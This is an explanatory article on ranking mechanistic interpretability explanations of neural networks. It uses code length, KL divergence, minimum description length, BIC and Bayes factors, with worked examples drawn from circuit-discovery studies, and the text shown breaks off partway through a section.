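# Scoring Explanations of Neural Network Internals with Information Theory and Bayesian Model Comparison

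## Why explanations need ranking, and the measures used to rank them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. Researchers often end up with several conflicting accounts of the same behaviour. Information theory can be used to rank these accounts by measuring, in bits, how long each one is and how badly it predicts. Bayesian model comparison can be used to rank them by how probable each one is given the observations.

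Researchers can reach conflicting explanations of even very small networks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the reorderings of five objects, and concluded that the networks do this by multiplying matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and architecture and concluded that the networks sort the elements into cosets, which are shifted copies of a smaller group inside the larger one. The field had no agreed rule for choosing between the two accounts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, attributed this gap to a lack of rigorous evaluation.

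Researchers had enough data about neural networks but lacked systematic criteria for choosing between explanations of them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that a network is a deterministic function, and that researchers know its every weight, can repeat any run exactly and can alter any intermediate value. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), reports that without systematic criteria, researchers suspend judgement or fall back on personal preference. The gap remained in late 2026. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that different methods use incompatible metrics, so their results can't be compared. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) see attention moving from what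 researchers can observe inside a model to how those observations support an explanation.

### The objects under comparison

A mechanistic explanation is a claim about which algorithm a network runs and which of its parts carry out each step. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers interpret as representing one concept, such as the colour red. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers commonly look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to approximate activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers think produces a given behaviour.

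Researchers test such claims by replacing some internal activations during a run and recording how the output changes. In an interchange intervention, the replacement values come from a run on a different input. Suppose a network adds three numbers. Under one explanation, a certain layer stores the sum of the first two, and under a rival explanation, it stores the sum of the last two. Researchers could run the network on 1, 2, 3 but overwrite that layer with its activations from a run on 4, 5, 7. The output should be 9 + 3 = 12 if the layer stores the sum of the first two numbers, or 1 + 12 = 13 if it stores the sum of the last two.

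Faithfulness is how closely an explanation or circuit matches what the network does. Barez and colleagues set out the usual standard, under which a faithful circuit is necessary (the behaviour disappears when researchers remove it) and sufficient (the behaviour survives when they replace everything else with reference values). Few circuits strictly meet this standard, because networks often have redundant routes to the same answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. This distinction matters for ranking the two explanations of the adding network. A single interchange intervention can tell them apart, which ordinary inputs cannot do because both explanations give the correct sum on all of them.

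### Code length, entropy and KL divergence

Take a network that answers yes or no, and an explanation that yields a rule for predicting each answer with 90% confidence. A sensible score for the rule should be small when the prediction is right and large when it is wrong, and it should depend on how confident the rule was. Code length has these properties. It is the number of bits needed to send an outcome under a probability model, equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of the outcome's probability:

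L(x) = −log₂ P(x)

A right answer has probability 0.9 under the rule, so its code length is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. A wrong answer has probability 0.1 and a code length of 3.32 bits, about the same as 22 right answers. Pure guessing, which gives each option a probability of 0.5, would always take one bit per answer.

Code lengths in bits correspond to probabilities. A code assigns each possible outcome a string of zeros and ones, chosen so that no string is the beginning of another and a receiver can tell where each one stops. There are only two strings of length one and four of length two, just as at most two outcomes can have a probability of one half or more and at most four can have a quarter or more. Grünwald shows in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that every probability distribution has a code with lengths −log₂ P(x), and that every code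 of this kind defines a distribution, though its probabilities may add up to less than one. These lengths are often not whole numbers, and a sender can only send whole bits. But a sender who encodes a hundred answers as one block rounds up only once, which adds at most one bit to the whole block.

The 90% expresses how much the explanation leaves undetermined. It does not imply that the network behaves randomly; Grünwald stresses that using a code does not require believing that the data come from the matching distribution. Researchers must also fix the code before they see the data, because afterwards anyone can devise a code that represents the observed sequence with the single bit "1". With a code fixed in advance, the chance of shortening a run of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. An explanation tailored to known results has the same unfair advantage as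 a code devised afterwards, unless the score also counts the bits used to tailor it.

Entropy is the average code length when outcomes follow the very distribution behind the code:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

For the 90% rule, the average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.469 bits per answer. Over a hundred answers, ninety of them right, the total is 46.9 bits, compared with 100 bits for guessing.

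Now suppose the rule is overconfident, and the network agrees with it only 80% of the time. The average code length rises to 0.786 bits per answer. A code built for the true rate of 80% would average 0.722. The difference, 0.064 bits, is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the average extra code length that comes from using one distribution's code on outcomes drawn from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

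Here P is the distribution the outcomes follow and Q is the one the explanation predicts. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is not symmetric. It is 0.053 bits when the true probability is 90% and the predicted one is 80%, but 0.064 bits when the two are swapped. It is infinite if the explanation gives probability zero to something that can happen, so a rule stated with complete certainty has infinite divergence if it has any exceptions. Interpretability researchers often use KL divergence to compare a network's output distribution before and after an intervention. For a language model, this distribution consists of the probabilities it gives to every possible next word or word fragment.

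### Bayes' rule in odds form

The likelihood of an explanation is the probability it gives to the observations. With ninety right answers out of a hundred, the likelihood of the 90% rule (A) is 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or 2 to the power −46.9. The code length is this exponent with its sign reversed. Information theory and Bayesian statistics therefore measure fit with the same quantity, information theory on a logarithmic scale and Bayesian statistics on an ordinary one.

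Let a second explanation yield rule B, also with 90% confidence but right on 95 of the same hundred answers. Each extra right answer replaces a factor of 0.1 with a factor of 0.9, so it multiplies the likelihood by nine. Five of them multiply it by 9⁵, or 59,049. To turn this into a verdict, Bayes' rule needs one more ingredient, the prior, which is the probability given to each explanation before the observations are counted. In odds form the rule reads

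P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

where D stands for the data. The left side is the posterior odds. The first factor on the right is the Bayes factor, and the second is the prior odds. If A and B start level, the hundred answers leave B ahead by 59,049 to 1.

Some suspicion of a number that large is justified. The multiplication treats the hundred answers as independent evidence, so if half the test inputs are near-copies of one another, the true odds are much less lopsided. Bayes' rule in this form also compares only A with B. Both may be wrong, and a third explanation that nobody wrote down may fit far better than either.

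Explanations often leave some number open. One might hold that the network follows a certain rule without fixing how reliably it does so. Such an explanation has no single likelihood, because each value of the free parameter θ gives a different one. Bayesian comparison then uses the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, which is the likelihood averaged over the free parameters with weights W(θ) from a prior on their values:

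P(D | M) = Σ P(D | θ) W(θ)

For a continuous parameter, the sum becomes an integral. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods. When neither explanation has free parameters, as with A and B above, it reduces to a ratio of plain likelihoods. The averaging already penalises vague explanations, because an explanation that could fit almost any result spreads its probability over all those results and assigns little to the one that occurred.

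### A short description is a probable one

Fit alone cannot settle a ranking, since a long enough explanation can list every answer and make no errors. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, prefers the explanation with the smallest total description length. Its oldest form is the two-part code:

total length = L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the explanation H, and L(D | H) is the number needed to send the data D using H. Suppose rule A takes 40 bits to state, and rule B, which involves an extra component of the network, takes 60.

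| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Bits for the answers | 46.9 | 31.0 |
| Bits to state the rule | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Total | 86.9 | 91.0 |

Rule A wins by about 4.15 bits. B predicts better, but not by enough to make up for its length.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. A code of L bits corresponds to a prior of 2⁻ᴸ, so the two rules have priors in the ratio 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻⁶⁰, or 1,048,576 to 1 in favour of A. Dividing this by the factor of 59,049 in favour of B gives posterior odds of 17.8 to 1 for A, or 2 to the power 4.15. The two methods agree whatever the numbers, because minus the logarithm of prior times likelihood is L(H) + L(D | H), so the shortest two-part description is always the most probable explanation under the matching prior. More generally, Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, state that MDL is formally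 equivalent to selection by Bayes factor when it uses marginal likelihoods as its codes.

Description length therefore does not avoid priors. Choosing a language for stating explanations means choosing a prior, perhaps without noticing. If a different notation has a short name for B's extra component, and the gap in length falls from 20 bits to 10, B wins by almost 6 bits on the same evidence. Grünwald acknowledges that the data have one natural code once the explanation is fixed, but nothing similar guides the choice of code for explanations, and an ad hoc choice risks making the whole procedure arbitrary.

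More data helps up to a point. With the code for explanations held fixed, doubling the sample at the same success rates would give B a 31.7-bit advantage in fit, enough to outweigh its extra 20 bits of length. This remedy is less satisfactory for networks, because tests are easy to run and the weights already describe the network perfectly. A network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits to write out and predicts its own answers without error. Rule A, at 0.469 bits per answer, exceeds that total after about 34 million answers. Beyond that point, the raw weights would score better under the two-part code, though nobody would accept them as an explanation. The number of observations included therefore strongly affects how detailed the winning explanation is.

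Researchers must also decide what to describe. Sparse autoencoders are designed to give short descriptions of activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method designed to give short descriptions of the parameters that matter on each input, but acknowledges that this is only a proxy for the real target, a short description of the computation.

### Where the two families part

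A two-part code states the values of any free parameters, while a marginal likelihood averages over them. For example, if rule A's confidence is a free parameter with nine allowed values, from 10% to 90% in steps of 10%, the two-part code uses log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits to state the best value and 46.90 bits to send the answers, for a total of 50.07 bits. The marginal likelihood with equal weights on the nine values corresponds to 50.03 bits. Grünwald shows that averaging never gives the longer code when both use the same prior, because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term.

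The saving is trivial here because 90% fits much better than its neighbours, but it grows when many settings fit about equally well. If all nine had fitted as well as the best, the marginal likelihood would have added nothing to the 46.90 bits, while the two-part code would still have added 3.17 bits to specify a value that made no difference. The marginal likelihood is therefore better suited to a claim such as "the network runs this algorithm, with some constants or other". The two-part code's advantage for interpretability is that it gives one fully specified explanation that a person can read and test.

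MDL has other codes that include no parameters. A prequential code predicts each outcome from the ones before it and adds up the code lengths. For example, Laplace's rule sets the probability of another right answer at (right answers so far + 1) / (answers so far + 2). For rule A's hundred answers, this gives a total of 50.63 bits regardless of their order, which is exactly the code length given by the marginal likelihood with a uniform prior over all confidences from 0 to 100%. The regret is the excess over the code length for the best fixed confidence, here 3.74 bits. A natural reading is that the regret includes the bits needed to describe the model, even though the model was never written down. *Does Compression Imply Generalization* (2026) supports this reading by proving that the regret is an upper bound on a description length for a trained network's parameters, measured against the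 distribution of parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce.

Bayesian model comparison and MDL disagree more deeply about the prior. A Bayesian must supply a prior for the free parameters, whereas MDL allows codes that aren't based on a prior and are chosen to minimize worst-case regret. Grünwald and Roos consider this freedom the main thing that sets MDL apart. In large samples from well-behaved models, the choice hardly affects the ranking.

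### The Bayesian information criterion

Marginal likelihoods are often hard to compute, since they require an average over every setting of every parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the average with two quantities that are easy to get. In bits it reads

−log₂ P(D | θ̂) + (k/2) log₂ n

where θ̂ is the best-fitting parameter setting, k the number of free parameters and n the number of observations. (Textbooks usually print twice this amount, in natural logarithms; the ranking is the same.) The penalty has a simple origin. With n observations, data can pin a parameter down only to a precision of about 1/√n, so it is wasteful to state it more finely, and naming one of √n values takes ½ log₂ n bits. A hundred answers fix the confidence to within about a tenth, which is why the nine-value code did so well.

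For rule A with its confidence left open, k is 1 and n is 100. The BIC gives 46.90 + 3.32 = 50.22 bits, compared with the exact 50.63. A fuller approximation in Grünwald adds terms for the prior density at the best fit and for how sharply the likelihood peaks there, and it reproduces the 3.74-bit penalty to within a hundredth of a bit. The BIC drops these terms because they do not grow with n, but in small samples they can determine the ranking. Grünwald gives the example of two laws from psychophysics, Fechner's and Stevens's, which relate the strength of a stimulus to how strong it feels. The BIC penalises them equally because each has two parameters, although Stevens's law can fit random noise better.

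The BIC approximation requires a sample much larger than the number of parameters, best-fitting values well inside their allowed range, and a regular model. A model is regular, roughly, if its likelihood has a single smooth peak that narrows in every direction as data accumulates. Coin-toss models and many standard families are regular, but mixtures of distributions are not. The second condition fails when, for example, a rule is right on all hundred answers, because its best-fitting confidence is then 100%, the edge of the range. In that case, the exact marginal likelihood with a uniform prior corresponds to 6.66 bits, while the BIC gives 3.32, half the correct figure.

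Neural networks badly violate the conditions because many different settings of their weights compute the same function. Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that covers such models, measures complexity by how fast the volume of parameter settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε decreases. In a regular model with k parameters, that volume shrinks like ε to the power k/2. In a network, the exponent, which Barez and colleagues call the local learning coefficient, can be much smaller than half the number of weights. The BIC is therefore a reasonable shortcut for an explanation with a few free constants and many test runs, but a parameter count is a poor measure of complexity when the explanation is itself a network, such as a sparse autoencoder with millions of weights.

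### The order of a comparison

A comparison starts by stating each candidate explanation precisely enough that it gives a probability to every possible result of the chosen runs and interventions. The next step is to measure how well each candidate fits the actual results, as a code length or a likelihood. The comparison then accounts for each candidate's complexity through its description length, its prior or the averaging in its marginal likelihood. Adding the code length and description length in bits, or multiplying the Bayes factor by the prior odds, gives the ranking. The last step is to check that the lead is larger than chance would produce and that it holds under a different choice of description language, prior or test inputs.

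## Stating the candidates so that they can be scored

An explanation's score depends on four choices researchers make before computing it: the behaviour to be explained, the test inputs, the observations that count as data, and the list of candidates. Changing one of these choices can reverse a ranking even when the network stays the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out similar requirements: a weighted set of questions about the network, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure of how far an explanation's answers are from the network's. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and found apparently significant activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests.

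### Behaviour, inputs and observations

A task's name rarely specifies exactly which behaviour is to be explained. Most methods return one circuit per dataset, which assumes that the network handles every example the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from variants of one task can share few connections and perform poorly on each other's examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes similar instability when researchers use different examples of the same concept.

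Researchers need to state the mix of inputs because it can change which explanation scores higher. Suppose explanation X predicts the network correctly on 95% of questions with one wording and 60% with another, while Y is right on 85% of questions with either wording. X scores higher if nine tenths of the test questions use the first wording (91.5% against 85%), but Y scores higher if the two wordings are equally common (85% against 77.5%).

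The data can be outputs, activations or the results of interventions. Interventions can distinguish explanations that predict the same outputs, as with the adding network described earlier, but the kind of intervention matters. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected twelve neurons in a small language model answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But the lead barely changed when Yavuz gave the twelve neurons the values they take on other questions, because their activations are nearly the same on every question. The zeroing results are explained equally well by the neurons identifying the right capital or by their supplying a constant signal the model needs, but the replacement results favour the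 constant signal.

Researchers must also specify how they run a circuit on its own. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared two common methods. The first keeps only the circuit's connections, while the second keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one connection in the circuit. In the largest model they studied, switching from the first method to the second raised the accuracy of one partial circuit by 85 percentage points.

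### What a candidate must include

A candidate needs an algorithm and a mapping, the rule that says which activations correspond to which values in the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently complicated mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They also fitted flexible mappings to language models with random weights on indirect object identification, a task in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "After Ann and Bob sat down, Bob passed the salt to" with "Ann". The models could not do the task, but the mappings still reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, meaning that the algorithm correctly predicted the result of every interchange intervention. Sutter and colleagues note that the problem does not arise when researchers allow only linear mappings, but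 some networks may store information in non-linear form. Researchers therefore have to limit the mappings in advance or penalize their complexity.

The size of the parts matters too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components recur across examples of a task but look much the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons differ between tasks but also vary from one example to the next. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the level of description as a hypothesis, which in a ranking would mean including candidates at more than one level.

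### When one wrong prediction is fatal

An explanation that specifies an exact algorithm predicts every result with certainty, so a single exception in a million runs makes its likelihood zero. Most explanations of real networks simplify, so most would have zero likelihood, and comparing two of them would mean dividing zero by zero. In other sciences, measurement error spreads predictions over a range of results, but a deterministic network has none, so researchers have to add that spread themselves.

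One remedy is to attach an error rate to the explanation, as with the 90% rules above. Suppose the network has two possible outputs, and an explanation with error rate ε makes k wrong predictions in n runs. Its code length is

L = −(n − k) log₂(1 − ε) − k log₂ ε

With the error rate ε set to 1%, an explanation with 3 errors in 1,000 runs takes 34.4 bits, and a rival with 30 errors takes 213.4. Each additional error adds log₂[(1 − ε)/ε], or 6.6 bits. At an error rate of 10%, it adds 3.2 bits. If both candidates use the same rate, and it is below one half, the one with fewer errors fits better. But the rate determines how much longer an explanation can be for each error it avoids. If avoiding one error makes an explanation 5 bits longer, the longer version scores better at 1% but worse at 10%. Researchers can avoid picking a rate by leaving it as a free parameter and using the marginal likelihood.

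The error rate gives credit for partial success and leaves the rest of the Bayesian method unchanged, so it is a good default for predictions that are either right or wrong. However, it treats errors as independent. A network repeats the same error whenever it gets the same input, and explanations tend to fail on particular kinds of input. An explanation that fails on every question with a certain wording therefore gets the same score as one with equally many scattered failures.

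Another remedy is to allow a tolerance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) calls an interpretation η-faithful if its output differs from the circuit's by at most η across the inputs of the task. This suits numerical outputs, for which requiring exact agreement is too strict, and researchers can choose η based on how they will use the explanation. On its own, though, a tolerance doesn't rank the candidates it accepts, and it still rules out a candidate if a single output differs by more than η.

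Spreading an explanation's probability evenly over its tolerance band turns the tolerance into a likelihood. For an output between 0 and 1, a band 0.2 wide saves 2.3 bits per observation compared with no prediction, and a band 0.1 wide saves 3.3. A narrower band scores better if the network's output stays inside it, but a wider band may allow a shorter description. Rate–distortion theory quantifies this tradeoff.

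The probability can also come from a reference class, a set of networks that researchers treat as equally likely by default. They might take networks with the same architecture and random weights, and ask what fraction would match the explanation as well as the real network does. If one in 1,024 would, the match is worth 10 bits. Surprise accounting uses counts of this kind. Researchers then don't have to treat the network as if it made random errors, and the comparison exposes explanations that would fit any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example using a version of the language model BERT with random weights. A simple classifier trained on its activations could predict, better than chance, whether sentences from film reviews were positive.

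Choosing the class is the difficult part. Random networks are easy to beat, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes passing such a test as a low bar. It suggests alternatives such as randomizing only some layers or using partly trained copies of the network. Each choice gives a different probability, so a score in bits means little unless researchers name the class.

### Thousands of perfect explanations

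A ranking may have no winner even when explanations fit the network perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) studied networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they listed every circuit, ran each on its own and kept the 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, consistently with the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. Starting from the algorithm, they took two candidate formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 mappings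 with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each formula.

Méloux and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons on simple logic gates and counted the explanations of each network. The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network.

| Search | Median, two neurons per layer | Median, five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| From the network to the algorithm | 38 | 910,000 |
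| From the algorithm to the network | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The counts from the first search are underestimates because Méloux and colleagues skipped the least sparse circuits to keep the search manageable.

Better training did not remove the problem. Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates. Some networks with random weights computed a gate by chance without training, and these also had several explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

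Some of these ties depend on the choice of data. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit, and two of them differ only in the final gate. One version of the gate outputs the opposite of its first input, and the other outputs 1 only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1. They disagree only when both gate inputs are 0, which never happens for any input to the network. An intervention that set both gate inputs to 0 could distinguish the two interpretations, but the consistency test used only ordinary inputs.

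When explanations fit equally well, Bayesian comparison can rank them only by their prior probabilities. If all 45,543 explanations are equally probable before the test, each still has a probability of 1 in 45,543 after it. For one explanation to be as probable as all the others together, the prior would have to favour it over each rival by about 45,542 to 1, or 15.5 bits. XOR is fully specified by four yes-or-no answers, or 4 bits, so the prior would contribute almost four times as much information as the behaviour. With 910,000 explanations, the prior would have to contribute 19.8 bits. More tests of the same kind would not help, because every explanation would pass them.

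Simplicity is the obvious source for those bits, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that it is enough. They report that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether researchers should dismiss an entirely different account because it involves one more node. Scoring by description length penalizes the larger explanation without dismissing it. If an extra node adds 5 bits, the larger explanation becomes 32 times less probable, and further evidence can reverse that. But a penalty for size cannot separate explanations of equal size, and the number of bits a node adds depends on the notation.

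Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict or control the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities and make the same predictions. This reply works if the tied explanations agree on everything their users care about. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that explanations with equal fit on the observed data can diverge arbitrarily on new data. Someone who wants to know how a network will behave after an edit may get a different answer from each explanation.

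Similar ties occur in language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 while penalising overlap with those they had already found. They obtained two circuits that each performed indirect object identification with 100% accuracy when everything else was set to zero. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits. Yavuz tested two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through its hero, Simba, to the answer "Scar". Copying the activations of twelve neurons from a question about the hero usually made the model prefer "Simba". This worked in 28 cases across three models, and in 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the preference.

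### Whether two candidates really compete

Some of these rivals may be the same explanation in different words. In another example from Méloux and colleagues, one formula describes XOR as "at least one, and not both", and another as "neither both nor none". The intermediate steps of both formulas are assigned to the same two neurons, and each step in one is the negation of the corresponding step in the other. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on both neurons turns one explanation into the other.

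Ranking equivalent candidates separately can put the wrong explanation first. Suppose one explanation appears in twenty equivalent versions, each with a posterior probability of 3%, and a different explanation has 40%. The second explanation ranks highest, even though the first has 60% in total. Researchers should add up the probabilities of equivalent candidates, provided they did not give an explanation extra prior probability for each new version.

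Sun and Toneva propose a test for equivalence that does not require knowing the explanations. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To apply this to two models, they create variants of each by altering components that do not affect its behaviour. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model. They measure resemblance by how well a linear function converts one set of activations into the other. If the model's own variant is closer only half the time, the activations do not distinguish the two models, and the score, called congruity, is 1. If its own variant is always closer, congruity is 0.

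They calibrated the test on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the test can also detect partial similarity.

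Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 models with Pythia, another family of language models, on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. These values agree with the earlier studies, but they are weaker evidence than the calibration because models in one family also share training data and design, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they run.

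Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits within the same model are equivalent. The models had to copy a word that had followed a certain sequence earlier in the text. The researchers divided words into four bands by how common they are, added a mixed control condition, and extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, 75 in all. Circuits from different bands shared between 37% and 76% of their combined connections, depending on the model. This could mean that the models process rare and common words by different mechanisms.

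The functional tests supported the opposite conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in only one condition's circuits and added them to the core that all conditions shared. The resulting gain in accuracy on other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the connections' own condition. The connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in all but the smallest model. In those models, replacing activations from one band with those from another also gave the expected result in at least 94% of cases.

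A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one, so the researchers trained small networks to follow two rules, copying from the text or recalling a memorized answer, with a cue indicating which to use. They first confirmed by separate interventions that six of the networks used different components for each rule. In these six, the two rules' circuits shared 21% of their connections, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other (a transfer of −6%). The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in networks built to have them. It would miss differences between positions in the text or between features inside a component.

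These results make low overlap poor evidence of distinct mechanisms, but they do not fully explain the findings of Chen and colleagues. The circuits for copying had a large common core, whereas the two for indirect object identification overlapped about as much as chance would predict. Chen and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms coexist, but one of their own results complicates this. When they removed the first circuit from the network, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing between two names, even though the remaining network contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit when the first is missing. Either way, the two circuits are not simply independent copies, and we cannot tell from accuracy or overlap whether they count as one explanation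 or two.

### When every candidate is wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes ties between good explanations from misspecification, where even the best admissible explanation fits poorly. Posterior odds do not reveal misspecification. Suppose two explanations each predict a network's yes-or-no answers with 90% confidence, but one is right on only 60 of 100 answers and the other on 55. The five extra right answers put the first ahead by 59,049 to 1, the same lead in fit that rule B had over rule A. If these two are the only candidates, Bayes' rule gives the first a probability of more than 99.99%. But encoding the answers takes 142.0 bits with the first explanation and 157.8 with the second, compared with 100 for random guessing, so a coin would be a better model of the network than either.

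The simplest safeguard is to include a baseline, such as guessing among the candidates, and to report code lengths as well as odds. A candidate called "something else" can't serve as this baseline because it makes no predictions and so has no likelihood. Lowering the winner's confidence doesn't make it better than guessing either. With a uniform prior over all confidence levels, 60 right answers out of 100 take 100.1 bits, compared with 100 bits for guessing.

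Comparison with a baseline can detect only very poor lists of candidates. A candidate that is right 90% of the time easily beats guessing, but the true explanation may still be missing from the list. The pattern of the candidate's errors can help show whether it is. If a network uses different mechanisms for two kinds of question, an explanation with a single mechanism will fail mostly on one kind. Suppose all ten of rule A's errors fall among twenty questions with the same wording. Encoding those twenty answers as guesses takes 20 bits, and Laplace's rule encodes the other eighty, all correct, in 6.3 bits. The total of 26.3 bits is 20.6 fewer than rule A's 46.9, which suggests that the list lacks an explanation for that wording. If researchers noticed the wording only after seeing the errors, they must subtract from this saving the bits needed to pick it out from the groupings they could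 have tried.

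## Measuring how well an explanation fits

The most common fit score for a circuit is the KL divergence between the network's normal outputs and its outputs when researchers replace everything outside the circuit. For a network M and a circuit S, the score on one prompt x is

KL(p_M‖p_S) = Σ p_M(y | x) log₂ [p_M(y | x) / p_S(y | x)]

where y runs over the possible next words. Researchers average the score over many prompts, and a lower average means a closer fit.

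Suppose that, in the sentence about Ann, Bob and the salt, the network gives "Ann" a probability of 80%, "Bob" 15% and all other words together 5%, while the circuit gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The divergence is 0.13 extra bits per word. Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which give the result in nats. One nat is 1.44 bits.

If circuit A's divergence from the network averages 0.10 bits per output and circuit B's averages 0.13, encoding 1,000 words drawn from the network takes about 30 fewer bits with A, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of roughly a billion in A's favor. Researchers can make this factor as large as they like by drawing more words, so the divergence per output is more informative.

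Even that number is hard to judge without a comparison. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit scored better than all 100. This is a useful minimum check, but it is little help in deciding which of two good circuits fits better.

### Choosing the replacement values

Researchers usually set the activations outside the circuit to zero, to each component's mean over a set of prompts, or to values resampled from a run on another prompt. Zeroing removes everything a component contributes, including anything that stays the same on every prompt. Means and resampled values remove only what varies between prompts, and they usually keep the network closer to its normal range of activations. This is why Yavuz's twelve neurons looked important when they were zeroed but unimportant when their activations were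 replaced.

The choice can even change which circuit is correct. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) studied a tiny network compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known exactly. At each position in a text, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections supplies only the position of each character, which does not depend on the text. Resampling therefore leaves this information intact, but zeroing destroys it, so the circuit needs the connection only under zeroing.

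Three automated search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit in this network. They used resampled values or an approximation to them, while the reference circuit was based on zeros. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit based on resampling and adapted all three methods to work on connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

The replacement is therefore part of the definition of the behaviour. For indirect object identification, Miller and colleagues recommend zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name comes next, and mean values if it should include only the mechanism that chooses between names. Circuits scored with different replacements are tested on different tasks, so their scores should not be ranked together.

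Other details of the method also affect the score. In the original measurement, the best-known circuit for this task in GPT-2 preserved 87% of the network's preference for the right name, computed from logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Miller and colleagues found that replacing connections instead of whole components raised this figure, and that the median went well above 100% when they also limited replacement to the positions the circuit specifies. Replacing activations at every position lowered the figure. On some individual prompts, it reached tens of thousands of percent.

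An average of percentages can look good because a circuit's overshoot on one prompt cancels its undershoot on another. KL divergence avoids this problem because it is never negative. A circuit could still have a low average divergence and fail badly on a few prompts, so the spread is worth reporting too.

### Better scores for worse circuits

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the KL score ranks circuits correctly. They used four tasks with previously published circuits in pretrained language models, and ten artificial networks with known mechanisms. They compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit may score better just because it keeps more of the network.

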